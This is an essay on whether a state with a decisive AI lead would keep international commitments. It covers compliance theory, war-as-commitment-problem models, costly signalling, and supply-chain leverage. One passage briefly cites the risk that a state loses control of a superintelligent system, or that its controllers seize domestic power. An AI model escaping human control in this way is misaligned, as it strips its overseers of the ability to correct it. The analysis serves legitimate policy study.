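# Whether a State with a Decisive AI Lead Would Keep Its International Legal Commitments

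## What a decisive AI lead is and why states usually keep their legal commitments

International law has no police force, yet states keep most of the treaties they sign. The usual explanations are that a state that broke its word would lose trade, allies, its good reputation abroad, or support at home. A state far ahead of all others in artificial intelligence (AI) might have much less to lose, and it is unclear whether it would still keep its commitments.

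Several powers might, for instance, sign a treaty that caps the computing power any of them may use to train an AI model. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) works through such a treaty with the NATO members and China as parties. Or a single government might pledge never to use AI to threaten the survival of other states, a promise that *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers for the United States. Suppose that some years later, a state that made either commitment has AI systems so far beyond everyone else's that no coalition could block it or punish it for a breach. It may no longer have the same reasons to keep its commitment.

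### A decisive lead and a lead of some months

A state has a decisive AI lead when AI gives it so large an advantage that other states, even together, could no longer stop it or seriously punish it. This is a form of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom named a "decisive strategic advantage" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) quotes his definition, under which an actor has a decisive strategic advantage when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination".

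A decisive AI lead is defined by what the leading state could do, even if it never uses its advantage. It might even gain that advantage lawfully. Forethought, a research organisation, asks whether the country ahead in AI could outgrow the others until it produced more than 99 per cent of world output, without committing aggression or breaking any norms.

Being some months ahead is a much weaker position than having a decisive lead. A lead in months is the time between one country releasing its best model and another releasing a comparable one, and even a long lead can leave a rival free to resist. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949, yet the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948.

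A short lead could still grow into a decisive one. If two economies grow at the same exponential rate, the ratio between them stays constant. Forethought argues that advanced AI may instead make the larger economy grow faster, because output funds more AI labour, which produces more output. An early advantage would then widen by itself. But a country behind the frontier can copy technologies that the leader had to discover, which would limit the leader's advantage. Forethought finds this objection fairly convincing, and also notes that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth significantly.

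### The gap between the United States and China

No state holds a decisive AI lead in late 2026. The United States is ahead, with China months behind. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one index. In its data, which run to December 2025, every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. For example, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scored 144.6, about the same as the 144.9 scored by OpenAI's o4-mini, which was released in April 2025.

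US government tests in 2026 suggest the same. In May, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models. In July, it judged GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. The gap varies by field. Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, performed significantly below the newest frontier models on cyber tasks, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British and American government institutes.

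Comparisons of raw test scores make the race look closer. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese model was 3 per cent behind in October, down from about 15 per cent earlier in the year. On LiveBench, the leaderboard behind that figure, DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. According to MeriTalk's summary, Stanford's AI Index put the top American model 2.7 per cent ahead in March 2026 and found that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025. The two sources therefore disagree about the first months of 2026. Such percentages also depend heavily on the test, because strong models get similar scores once a test becomes easy for them. The estimates in months draw on a wider range of tests and deserve more weight.

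Comparisons of released models may understate the American lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months, because American companies often hold their best models back for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The same article reports an estimate by IFP, an American think tank, that the leading American companies have roughly 16 times the computing power of the Chinese ones, which alone should put them about 13 months ahead. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, closes about half of that gap. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation might widen the gap to nine months.

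Even if a state led by 13 months, its rival would reach the same capability about a year later, and would have nuclear weapons, exports and partners in the meantime. No one has established how many months would make a lead decisive. When Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could slow down, no one had a clear answer, even though that would take a smaller lead than a decisive one.

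### Legal and political commitments

A legal commitment is an obligation binding under international law. It can come from a treaty, which is an agreement, nearly always written, that states intend to be legally binding. It can also come from custom, when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. Envoys, for example, had immunity under custom for centuries before states wrote the rule into a convention in 1961. A third source is a binding ruling, such as a judgment of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in a case over which it has jurisdiction.

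A political commitment is a declaration or pledge that states make without intending to be legally bound. For example, 35 states signed the Helsinki Final Act on borders, security and human rights in 1975 and deliberately chose not to make it a treaty. A document's title does not determine whether it is legally binding. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that the signed minutes of a meeting of Gulf foreign ministers were a binding agreement between Qatar and Bahrain.

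Legal and political commitments differ in what happens when a state breaks them or wants to leave them. If a state breaches a legal commitment, the injured state may demand reparation and take countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be unlawful. If the commitment was only political, the injured state may protest or respond with unfriendly but lawful acts. A legal commitment is also harder to leave than a political one, which a government can drop as soon as it stops being useful. Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, a party may withdraw as the treaty provides or with the consent of all the other parties. If the treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 allows withdrawal only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it.

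None of this forces a state to comply. A court can find a state in breach, but other states have to enforce the ruling, and they could no longer do much against a state with a decisive AI lead. Whether that state keeps its commitments then depends on why states comply in the first place.

### The reasons for compliance

States often obey a rule because it matches what they wanted to do anyway. *The Limits of International Law* (2005), by Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner, calls this coincidence of interest and argues that it explains much of what lawyers regard as obedience. For example, navies at war often left coastal fishing boats alone. Lawyers saw this as a customary rule, but Goldsmith and Posner think the navies had better uses for their ships. They attribute other cases to coercion, in which a strong state makes a weaker one comply. They accept that states may cooperate when they expect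 to deal with each other again, but they do not think legal obligation itself influences what states do. On their account, a state with a decisive AI lead would comply when it suited its interests, and would be the one coercing others.

Andrew Guzman also treats states as self-interested, but in *How International Law Works* (2008) he argues that law changes the consequences they face for acting badly. Under reciprocity, if a state stops keeping an obligation, the other side stops too, so a government that harasses foreign diplomats puts its own at risk. Other states can also retaliate with a penalty that goes beyond suspending the same obligation, such as sanctions, but retaliating hurts them too, and they often prefer that someone else do it.

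Guzman emphasizes reputational harm most among the consequences of breaking a commitment. A state's reputation is what other states infer from its past conduct about whether it will keep future promises. A state with a bad record finds fewer partners and gets worse terms from them. Finke assumes a treaty without technical means of enforcement and expects reputation to be great powers' main reason to comply. He adds that a reputation is especially valuable if states with advanced AI still gain from trading with states that lack it, though it is uncertain whether they will.

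In *The New Sovereignty* (1995), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes doubted that states mostly breach treaties deliberately. They traced many breaches to vague treaty language, to governments that lack the money or staff to do what they promised, and to the time that large social and economic changes take. They therefore favored managing compliance through reporting, consultation, technical help, and patient argument about what the text means, with sanctions playing a small part. An AI treaty would raise many difficulties of this kind, such as good-faith disagreement over what counts as a single training run. But management helps states that are trying to comply, and a state with a decisive AI lead may stop trying.

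Thomas Franck asked why powerful states obey rules even when nobody can make them. In *The Power of Legitimacy Among Nations* (1990), he argued that some rules exert a "compliance pull" because states believe that the rule, and the process that produced it, ought to be obeyed. He tied the strength of that pull to how clear the rule is, whether it carries the marks of proper authority, whether it treats like cases alike, and whether it fits into the wider body of rules about how to make law. This reason for compliance does not depend on other states' ability to punish, but it does require the leading state to keep caring about right process.

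In *Why Do Nations Obey International Law?* (1997), Harold Koh looked for the reasons for compliance inside the state. He described a sequence in which governments, companies and campaigners interact across borders, the interaction forces someone to interpret a rule, and the interpretation then enters domestic law and official routine. He called the last step internalisation. After that, a government that wants to breach the rule must override its own statutes, courts and officials' habits, which does not obviously become easier when foreign states grow weaker.

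### High compliance and what it can predict

In *How Nations Behave* (1968), the American lawyer Louis Henkin wrote that breaches of international law are probably rare, and that nearly every state does what the law requires of it on nearly every occasion. Breaches make the news, but few people notice the treaties under which millions of letters cross borders and aircraft land. Henkin's description has held up well. It gives some reason to expect that a state with a decisive AI lead would comply too, but doesn't prove that it would.

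In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom accepted that compliance with treaties is high but denied that this shows much about the force of law, because states choose which treaties to sign and mostly choose ones that require little of them. They focused instead on a treaty's depth, by which they meant how far it makes a state depart from what it would have done without the treaty. The deeper the treaty, the more a state gains by cheating, and the larger the penalty needed to deter it.

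Suppose states agree to cap the computing power used in AI training, and each party's largest planned training run would use 10 units. Every party would comply with a cap of 12 units without changing its plans. A cap of 5 units would make each party give up half of what it wanted, and some would cheat unless cheating had serious consequences. If states only sign caps like the first, their perfect compliance is no evidence of whether they would comply with caps like the second.

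Later work on monetary law shows how much this can matter. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that had accepted a duty under the International Monetary Fund's articles not to restrict current payments were less likely to restrict them. When Jana von Stein reexamined the question in 2005 and accounted for the fact that the governments that signed were already likely to comply, the apparent effect of the commitment shrank considerably.

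The selection argument matters more for predicting the behavior of a leading state than of an ordinary one, because a commitment can become deeper after it is signed. Its depth depends on what the state would otherwise do, and a decisive lead changes that. The cap of 12 units does not constrain a state whose largest planned run is 10, but it becomes a very deep commitment once that state could profitably use 100. Similarly, a pledge to respect the sovereignty of other states requires little restraint from a government until it is able to overthrow them. So a state may have complied perfectly with a treaty for decades without ever having had a strong reason to break it.

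Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument implies that we cannot infer from the overall rate of compliance whether a leading state would keep its commitments. It does not show that such a state would break them, because legitimacy or internalised rules might lead it to keep even a deep commitment. Depth is also hard to measure, since nobody observes what a state would have done without the treaty. More useful evidence comes from cases in which a powerful state had a strong reason to break a rule and little to fear from those on the other side.

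## When keeping a promise pays, and what a large shift in power does to it

A government considering breaking a commitment can compare what it would gain with what it would lose, abroad and at home. A simple condition combines these gains and losses.

### The compliance condition

A state complies when

g ≤ δL/(1−δ) + D

Here g is the one-time gain from breach, and L is what other states withdraw in each later period, such as trade or military cooperation. D is the loss from domestic consequences, such as lost votes, lawsuits, and officials who resign or refuse orders. δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the state gives to the next period compared with this one. If δ is 0.8 and a period is a year, a loss of 10 next year matters as much as a loss of 8 today, and a loss of 10 the year after matters as much as 6.4 today. A loss of L in every future period then adds up to δL +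 δ²L + δ³L + …, which equals δL/(1−δ).

Suppose a state would gain 10 by breaking a treaty, and δ is 0.8, so that δ/(1−δ) is 4. If other states would withdraw benefits worth 4 in each later period, the state would lose 16 by breaking the treaty, so it complies. If they would withdraw only 2, it would lose 8, so it breaks the treaty unless the domestic loss, D, is at least 2. The result also depends on the state's patience, δ. With L at 4 and D at 0, the state complies only if δ is at least about 0.71. A government that expects to lose office soon, and cares little about what comes after, might therefore break a treaty that a more secure government would keep.

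The condition treats the state as a single actor, though ministries often disagree. It assumes that everyone notices a breach and agrees that it is one, and that other states keep up the penalty forever, though they often give up. It also leaves out states that keep a rule because they think they should, unless we count their reluctance to break it as part of D.

A more serious omission for a leading state is that a breach may destroy the states that would have imposed the penalty. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight, so a promise to leave each other alone would suit them both. But the prospect of future dealings cannot support that promise, however long they expect to live side by side, because a dead gunslinger cannot retaliate. Similarly,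 if a state breaks its promise by overthrowing another government, L includes only what third parties would withdraw.

The condition also takes g and L as fixed, and a growing AI lead would change both.

### The power-shift problem

A state that gains power may no longer find it worthwhile to keep a promise it made when it was weaker. Fearon showed that this power-shift problem can cause a war even when both states know everything about each other and their aims never change. Because war is destructive, there is usually some way to divide what is in dispute that both sides would prefer to fighting. They may still fight if one of them could not be trusted to respect that division after becoming stronger.

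Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods, and one is about to gain a large AI lead over its rival. If they fight in the first period, the winner takes both prizes, and the war reduces the rival's payoff by 0.05. The leading state would win a war in the first period with a probability of 0.4, and in the second, when its new AI systems are ready, with a probability of 0.9.

If the rival fights now, it has a 0.6 chance of winning the prize for both periods, worth 2 in total, so it can expect 1.2 minus 0.05 in war losses, or 1.15. If it waits, the leading state can give it at most the whole first-period prize of 1. In the second period, the rival would have only a 0.1 chance of winning the remaining prize of 1. War would then be worth 0.1 minus 0.05, or 0.05, and the leading state would not need to offer more than that. The rival therefore fights now, because waiting brings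 it at most 1.05, which is less than 1.15.

To keep the peace, the leading state would have to give up 0.15 of the second prize. It would be glad to promise this, because handing over the whole first prize and 0.15 of the second would leave it with 0.85, whereas a war today would bring it at most 0.8. But once the second period arrives, it could hand over only 0.05 and keep 0.95. The rival can foresee this and does not believe the promise, so they fight a war that both would have given something up to avoid. A rival that bargained well might do slightly better, since the leading state would also want to avoid the cost of a second-period war. But the rival's share would still fall short of 0.15 if that war would cost the leading state less than 0.05, and a state with a 0.9 chance of winning might well expect the cost to be that low.

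This example has no third period, so other states have nothing left to withdraw, and L is zero. The leading state gains 0.1 by breaking its promise. If it would also lose at least 0.1 at home by doing so, it would keep the promise, the rival would know this, and the two states would have no reason to fight.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found the same mechanism in several models of war, including those in which each side wants to strike first. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts more from one period to the next than the states together save by not fighting. In the example, suppose war costs the leading state nothing. If it waits, what it can expect from fighting rises by 0.1, from 0.8 to 0.9, while peace saves only the 0.05 that war would cost the rival, so bargaining breaks down.

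Powell also restates a version of Fearon's model in which bargaining never ends. A war destroys a fraction d of everything in dispute, and the rising state's chance of winning jumps once, by Δ. If both states care about the future almost as much as the present, the declining state attacks when Δ(1−d) is greater than d. For the jump from 0.4 to 0.9, Δ is 0.5, so the declining state attacks if war would destroy less than a third of what is in dispute. A war between nuclear powers could easily destroy more than that.

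The speed of the shift also matters. If war destroys a fifth of what is in dispute, a single jump of 0.5 is enough to cause a war, because 0.5 × 0.8 is 0.4. If the same rise came in ten equal steps, each would contribute only 0.04, and the rising state could concede enough to keep the peace at every step. On this model, a lead that grew over a decade would therefore be less dangerous than one that arrived within a few months.

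### The type-shift problem

Fearon and Powell hold each state's aims fixed in these models, but Patell and Guest point out that aims can also change. A state may make a promise sincerely, but new leaders may then take office, or the same leaders may want different things once they could dominate everyone else. A record of moderation provides only weak reassurance about this type-shift problem, because no official has ever held the kind of power that a decisive AI lead would bring.

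Patell and Guest work out how much of this risk a rival would accept. Suppose the rival would lose c in a preventive war, and V if the leading state later used its lead against it. If a restrained state turns aggressive with probability p, the rival's average loss from waiting is pV, so it stays at peace only if p is no greater than c/V. For example, if it would lose 20 in a war and 100 if subjugated, any risk above 20 per cent makes war the better choice, even if the rival is certain that the present government means what it says.

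In the compliance condition, the power-shift problem mainly lowers L. The type-shift problem raises g, because a government that wants to dominate others gains more from a breach. Treaties are especially vulnerable to the type-shift problem because they can last for decades and the government that signs one cannot choose its successors.

### Which signals could a rival believe?

A state that wants others to believe its promise can attach a cost to the promise. Patell and Guest take four kinds of costly signal from the political scientist Kai Quek and ask whether any could reassure a rival that expects the United States to gain a decisive lead. In their model, the leading state is either restrained or aggressive, and the rival cannot tell which. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war. If it does not, the leading state gains a decisive lead and chooses whether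 to use it against the rival.

Suppose the leading state would lose 4 in a preventive war. If there is no war, an aggressive state would gain 10 by using its lead against the rival, while a restrained state would gain nothing by doing so.

Sunk costs are costs that a state pays now, whatever it does later. In an ordinary crisis, they can show that a state is serious. Mobilising an army is expensive, so a government that did not intend to fight might decide against it. But sunk costs work badly as a promise of restraint. In the example, a restrained state would pay up to 4 to avoid the war. An aggressive state would pay up to 14, because it would avoid the war and also get to use its lead. The aggressive state would therefore pay any price that the restrained state would, so the rival learns nothing from the payment.

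Instalment costs, such as the upkeep of a military base abroad, fail for the same reason. They fall due later, but the state still pays the same amount whether it keeps its promise or breaks it, so they give it no added reason to keep the promise once it has the lead.

A state ties its hands when it arranges to suffer a penalty only if it breaks its word. It usually does this by making a public promise that voters and foreign governments would punish it for breaking. If the penalty in the example were at least 10, even an aggressive state would keep its word. The rival could then rely on the promise without knowing which kind of state it faced. So tying hands can work in principle, if the penalty is large enough to deter the most aggressive government that might later take office.

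Patell and Guest think reputational penalties would probably be too small to make the leading state's promises credible by themselves. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to benefit. Foreign governments punish a broken promise in later dealings, which the leading state might no longer need. Patell and Guest still expect some penalty, because a state that ruled others by force would give up the chance to prosper peacefully with its reputation intact.

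A government could raise the domestic part of the penalty by law. Patell and Guest suggest requiring the president to consult Congress before any use of force against a foreign state, which would give opponents a formal chance to object. The wording would matter because an attack by AI systems might involve no soldiers and last only a few hours. A bill introduced in 2014 but never enacted would not have covered such an attack, since it applied to combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were expected to last, more than a week.

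Reducible costs are those a state pays in advance and recovers only if it keeps its promise, such as assets placed in escrow with a third party. Here too the amount would have to be at least 10. Patell and Guest count this among the more promising signals, and it does not depend on angry voters or on foreign partners whom the leading state still needs. But the stake has to be large relative to the state's future wealth. If AI made the American economy many times bigger, a sum that seemed enormous when the treaty was signed could become easy to give up.

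A signal could work only if it made breaking a commitment worse for the state than keeping it, which is hard to do. Patell and Guest also consider foreclosure guarantees, which would make the forbidden act impossible rather than just disadvantageous.

### Does a decisive lead defeat outside constraint by definition?

Arguably, none of this could bind a state with a decisive AI lead. Most of the harm a state suffers for breaking a treaty comes from other states, and a decisive lead by definition puts a state beyond their power to punish. Other states could not hold it to its earlier promises, and their independence would depend on its goodwill. That would give them a self-interested reason to attack before it gained the lead.

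The argument is right that L falls to about zero if other states can withdraw almost nothing that matters. The condition for compliance then becomes g ≤ D. But the definition covers only what other states can do, not D, so it cannot establish that a leading state would break its commitments. A president with a decisive AI lead over China might still face elections, judges, and generals who refuse an unlawful order.

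These domestic consequences would have to be much more severe than before, however. In the earlier example, where the gain from breach was 10 and L was 2, a D of 2 was enough to make the state comply. With L at zero, D has to be 10. The leading state would still keep many commitments. It would gain little by arresting foreign diplomats, for instance, and mild objections at home could be enough to prevent it. The definitional argument is strongest for commitments that the leading state would gain a lot by breaking, which are also the ones its rivals worry about most.

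D could shrink as well. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that an AI system able to overpower foreign armies would also give the few people who controlled it a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country. A coup would become much easier, and courts and legislatures might no longer be able to check them. This remains a conjecture because nobody has built such a system, but we cannot assume that the domestic consequences a government faces today would last after it gained a decisive lead. They would be more likely to last if several institutions shared control of the system.

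A decisive lead could also be temporary. Suppose that the state in the earlier example, which gains 10 from breach and has a δ of 0.8, faces no domestic costs. Other states could withdraw nothing for two periods after the breach, but would withdraw 4 in every period from then on. The expected loss would be about 10.2, just enough to make the state comply. If they were powerless for three periods, the loss would be about 8.2 and the state would breach. So even a state that nobody can punish today may have some reason to keep its word, if it expects others to catch up and cannot use its lead to stop them.

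### Rivals who are not sure

The models above mostly assume that the rival knows a decisive lead is coming. Patell and Guest think governments would be much less certain in practice. A rival might not be sure that a decisive lead is technically possible, that the United States is about to gain one, or that it would use the lead to destroy other states.

A rival's estimate of the overall risk is the product of its estimates for each step. Suppose it thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a decisive lead is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would gain one if so, and an 80 per cent chance that Washington would then use it against the rival. The overall risk is 24 per cent. If the rival would go to war over any risk above 20 per cent, as in the earlier example, it attacks. Suppose instead that American promises, backed by some real sacrifice, reduce the last figure from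 80 to 50 per cent. The overall risk falls to 15 per cent and the rival stays at peace, though it still thinks an American government with a decisive lead would be as likely as not to turn on it. Several weak signals might together achieve this, even if none would persuade a rival that was sure the United States would gain a decisive lead and use it against them. Patell and Guest add that the reassurance may only have to last until the rival can catch up.

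This is a good reply to the claim that a preventive war would be unavoidable, but a rival's doubt about the leading state's aims may not last. Powell describes Britain as uncertain about Hitler's aims for much of the 1930s, when it made a series of concessions in the hope of satisfying him. War came after British leaders grew more confident about what he wanted and concluded that they could not accept it. A rival watching an American lead grow might follow a similar course.

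Partial reassurance also does little to show whether the leading state would comply. A rival may reasonably prefer a 15 per cent risk to a war, but if the leading state then breaks its promise, the rival will have no way to enforce it.

### Fear of war as a way to sustain an agreement

Katzke and Futerman think that fear of a preventive war could help sustain an agreement. They consider a race to build artificial superintelligence, an AI system that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, and assume for the sake of argument that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. In that case, a rival would see the project as a threat to its survival and might attack the data centers or chip factories before the work was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons to try to keep the war limited. A state could avoid a serious risk of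 attack only if its rivals expected to win the race themselves or did not understand what was at stake, or if it could keep the project secret.

Katzke and Futerman add two further dangers, that the state loses control of the system and that the system destroys its political institutions from within. They argue that, given all three dangers, each state would prefer that nobody raced. They call this a trust dilemma, in which both sides do best by cooperating but each wants to defect if it expects the other to. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will is more than one in nine. Inspectors would not need to catch every violation, and Katzke and Futerman suggest that once leaders understood the danger, the prospect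 of war "may be enforcement enough".

The conclusion depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If a government believed it could win the race safely and that victory was worth 20, it would race even if it were sure its rival was holding back. The agreement would then collapse without an outside penalty. Katzke and Futerman give reasons for their low figure, but a confident government might not accept them. The two also concede that no realistic commitment between states could change the payoffs when survival is at stake. They rely instead on each side being able to monitor the other, which they think is feasible because training such a system would require huge data centers. Monitoring would become harder if developers could spread the training across many smaller sites.

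It is also unclear how likely an attack is. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the states that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict, but the players did not have to bear the consequences. Patell and Guest note that researchers' estimates of the likelihood of a preventive war vary widely.

Even a credible threat would work only until the system was finished. Katzke and Futerman say an attack would have to come before then, because afterwards the state that built it could no longer be deterred. Fear of war might therefore persuade a state to keep a treaty against building superintelligence while its rivals could still stop the project, but once it had a decisive lead, that fear would give it no reason to keep that treaty or any other.

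## How far an AI lead would free a state from trade, allies and nuclear deterrence

A leading state could ignore foreign penalties only if L, the value of what other states can withdraw from it, fell close to zero. For that to happen, the state would have to stop needing foreign goods and allies, and its rivals' nuclear weapons would have to stop deterring it. An AI lead might bring about some of these changes much sooner than others, or might never bring them about.

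### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Forethought gives the most detailed argument that AI could end a state's economic dependence. It begins with economies that do not trade and whose growth rates rise in proportion to their size. If an economy starts with output Y₀, its output after t years is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where k is how strongly size speeds up growth. Suppose the leading state produces 60 units, the rest of the world produces 40 as a single bloc, and k is 0.001. At first the leading state grows by 6 per cent a year and the rest by 4 per cent. After ten years they produce 150 and 67 units, so the leading state's share has risen from 60 to 69 per cent. After 15 years they produce 600 and 100, and its share is 86 per cent. Soon afterwards the formula gives infinite output, so it can only describe growth for a limited time.

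Countries that trade freely grow more like one economy, so the size of the trading bloc matters most. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it stopped trading, the rest of the world could outgrow it. But a state with more than half of world output could refuse to trade and still outgrow the rest of the world. It might never have to refuse, because other states would have reason to accept terms that preserved its lead.

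Forethought thinks the United States could come to produce more than half of the world's output. It says Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and estimates that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70 per cent. The estimate roughly works if the ratio of American output to everyone else's rises eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3. The share itself can't rise eightfold, because it is already about a quarter. But Britain is a weak precedent for economic independence. It started from a small share, never came near half of world output, and relied on imported cotton and foreign customers.

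Cutting off trade would also reduce the leading state's output, because no country makes everything it needs. Forethought supposes that a sudden break might reduce every country's output to a third of its previous level, which would leave the leading state's share unchanged. But the losses might not be equal. If the leading state's output fell from 60 units to 20 while the rest of the world's fell from 40 to 20, the leading state would no longer produce a majority of the total. Forethought considers a gradual separation more plausible, and suggests that a government whose economy was doubling every year might accept somewhat slower growth to gain dominance later.

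The leading state would also have to make a large, coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology. This is the condition Forethought is least sure a state would meet. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. A German manufacturer could use American AI to build robots in Germany, and those robots could then build more robots there. Washington would have to block many such sales, even though they would make Americans richer.

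The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but the White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, published in January 2026, describes a policy of "establishing global dominance through technology exports". Forethought thinks the most likely concerted effort is one in which the United States and its allies extend their chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. A concerted effort could also happen if a small group seized power in the leading state.

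Other states could attack the leading state, or refuse to sell it the parts it needed, before it had half of world output. Forethought leaves military intervention out of its analysis, so its argument shows at most what the leading state could achieve if its rivals let it keep growing.

A state that pulled ahead in AI might make its lead permanent by seizing resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a state that captured much of the rest would be very hard to catch up with. Doing so could conflict with the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which forbids states to appropriate outer space, including the moon and other celestial bodies.

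### When an early lead lasts

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, examines when a temporary lead in artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become lasting economic dominance. He models two blocs, a leader and a follower, and assumes that AGI can do any work that people do. Let x be the leader's advantage in the quality of its AI and z its advantage in how widely it uses AI, both on a logarithmic scale. Once the initial head start has faded, and if hardware is plentiful, they change as follows:

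rate of change of x = λₓx + βz

rate of change of z = ρx + λ_z z

The two λ terms describe how each advantage changes by itself. They are negative if the follower catches up by copying the leader. β measures how much the leader improves its AI by using it, and ρ measures how much improving the AI widens its use. When both λ terms are negative, the lead still grows if βρ is greater than λₓλ_z.

Suppose both λ terms are −0.2, so each advantage would halve in about three and a half years if nothing sustained it. Their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the follower catches up. If both are 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the lead grows, even though the follower is copying at the same rate. The lead also grows if λₓ is positive, meaning that better AI speeds up further AI development by more than copying helps the follower.

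A shortage of chips, data centers or power can limit how widely the leader uses its AI. But a richer leader can spend more on hardware, use more AI and become richer still. In that case the shortage mostly holds back the follower.

Because nobody knows the true values, Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges, and gave the leader a head start of three, six, 12 or 24 months. The follower tended to catch up in about a fifth of the runs. In about half of all runs, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. That share ranged from 39 per cent, with a three-month head start and slow investment, to 62 per cent, with a 24-month head start and fast investment. At a 100-fold gap, a leader that spent a tenth of its yearly income on AI hardware would be spending ten times the follower's entire yearly income.

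These shares are not probabilities, because they depend on the range Sytsma chose for λₓ. He drew it evenly from between −0.3 and 0.5, so in roughly five-eighths of the runs he assumed that a lead in AI quality would reinforce itself. Those runs produced 1,942 of the 2,024 cases of a 100-fold gap, which means that about 78 per cent of them reached the gap, compared with about 5 per cent of the others. The headline result therefore depends mostly on the assumption that a lead reinforces itself, which nobody can yet test.

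Sytsma also tested what a follower could achieve if it acted once the leader was five times richer. A strong package of measures, including restrictions on computing hardware and its supply chains, prevented a 100-fold gap in 93 per cent of cases without self-reinforcing progress, but fewer than 12 per cent of cases with it. Other states might therefore lose their leverage long before the leading state was fully dominant.

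Sytsma does not explicitly model trade or alliances, and he leaves open whether economic dominance would bring political or military control. Like Forethought, he treats all output as a single good, so neither model can represent a very rich state that has to stop production because it lacks one part.

### What the leading states need from others

The AI industry depends on equipment and components that only a few companies make. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that chipmakers use to print the finest patterns on advanced chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures most of the world's advanced chips, including the Nvidia processors that American AI companies use. It has a plant in Arizona, but most of its capacity is still in Taiwan. Nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors need comes from two South Korean companies,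 SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American company, Micron.

China is in a weaker position on chips, because export controls prevent its companies from buying the best chipmaking machines. It has the advantage in rare earths, metals used in strong magnets for motors, drones and missiles, and refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply. It also generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. American data center developers have large domestic gas supplies but must wait for power connections, and the country imports most of its large transformers. Some developers are looking for sites abroad. An American-Emirati project announced in May 2025 would put up to five gigawatts of data centers in Abu Dhabi, which would give another government some control over American computing power.

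A state cannot quickly replace these suppliers. Sytsma cites estimates of 2.5 to 6.5 years to build a chip factory and 1.25 to 5.5 years to build a data center. A state with a seven-month lead would lose it before a new factory opened. Advanced AI might shorten the work, but the factory would still need machines, some of which have only one supplier.

### The dispute over chips and rare earths

The United States and China each used this kind of dependence against the other in 2025. In April, after the United States raised tariffs on Chinese goods, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Exports fell sharply, and in May a shortage of magnets forced Ford to close a Chicago plant for a week. The United States then restricted several exports to China, including chip-design software. It lifted the software restrictions in July, after China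 agreed to approve more rare-earth exports. That month it also said it would let Nvidia resume selling China the H20, an AI chip it had restricted in April. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked this decision to the agreement on magnets.

The dispute resumed in the autumn. In late September, the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklist. On 9 October, China announced much broader controls, which would have covered some goods made abroad with tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths. President Trump threatened an additional tariff of 100 per cent. Three weeks later he met Xi Jinping in South Korea, and each government suspended its newest restrictions for a year.

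The United States led in AI throughout the dispute, but that did not help Ford get magnets. A shortage of a part that accounts for a tiny share of an economy's spending can still stop a factory, so a state with most of the world's output might remain vulnerable. But such leverage weakens with use. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to take a stake in MP Materials, which owns the country's main rare-earth mine, and guaranteed the company a minimum price for its products. China, meanwhile, encouraged its companies to buy domestic AI chips.

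The dispute also provides little evidence that suppliers would punish a broken treaty, because China was responding to American tariffs and controls that hurt it directly. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could do great damage to American AI companies, but they rely on American protection, and ASML needs American parts. They might therefore keep supplying the United States after it broke a promise to someone else. L depends on how much suppliers would actually withdraw, which could be much less than they are able to.

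### Defeating a nuclear second strike

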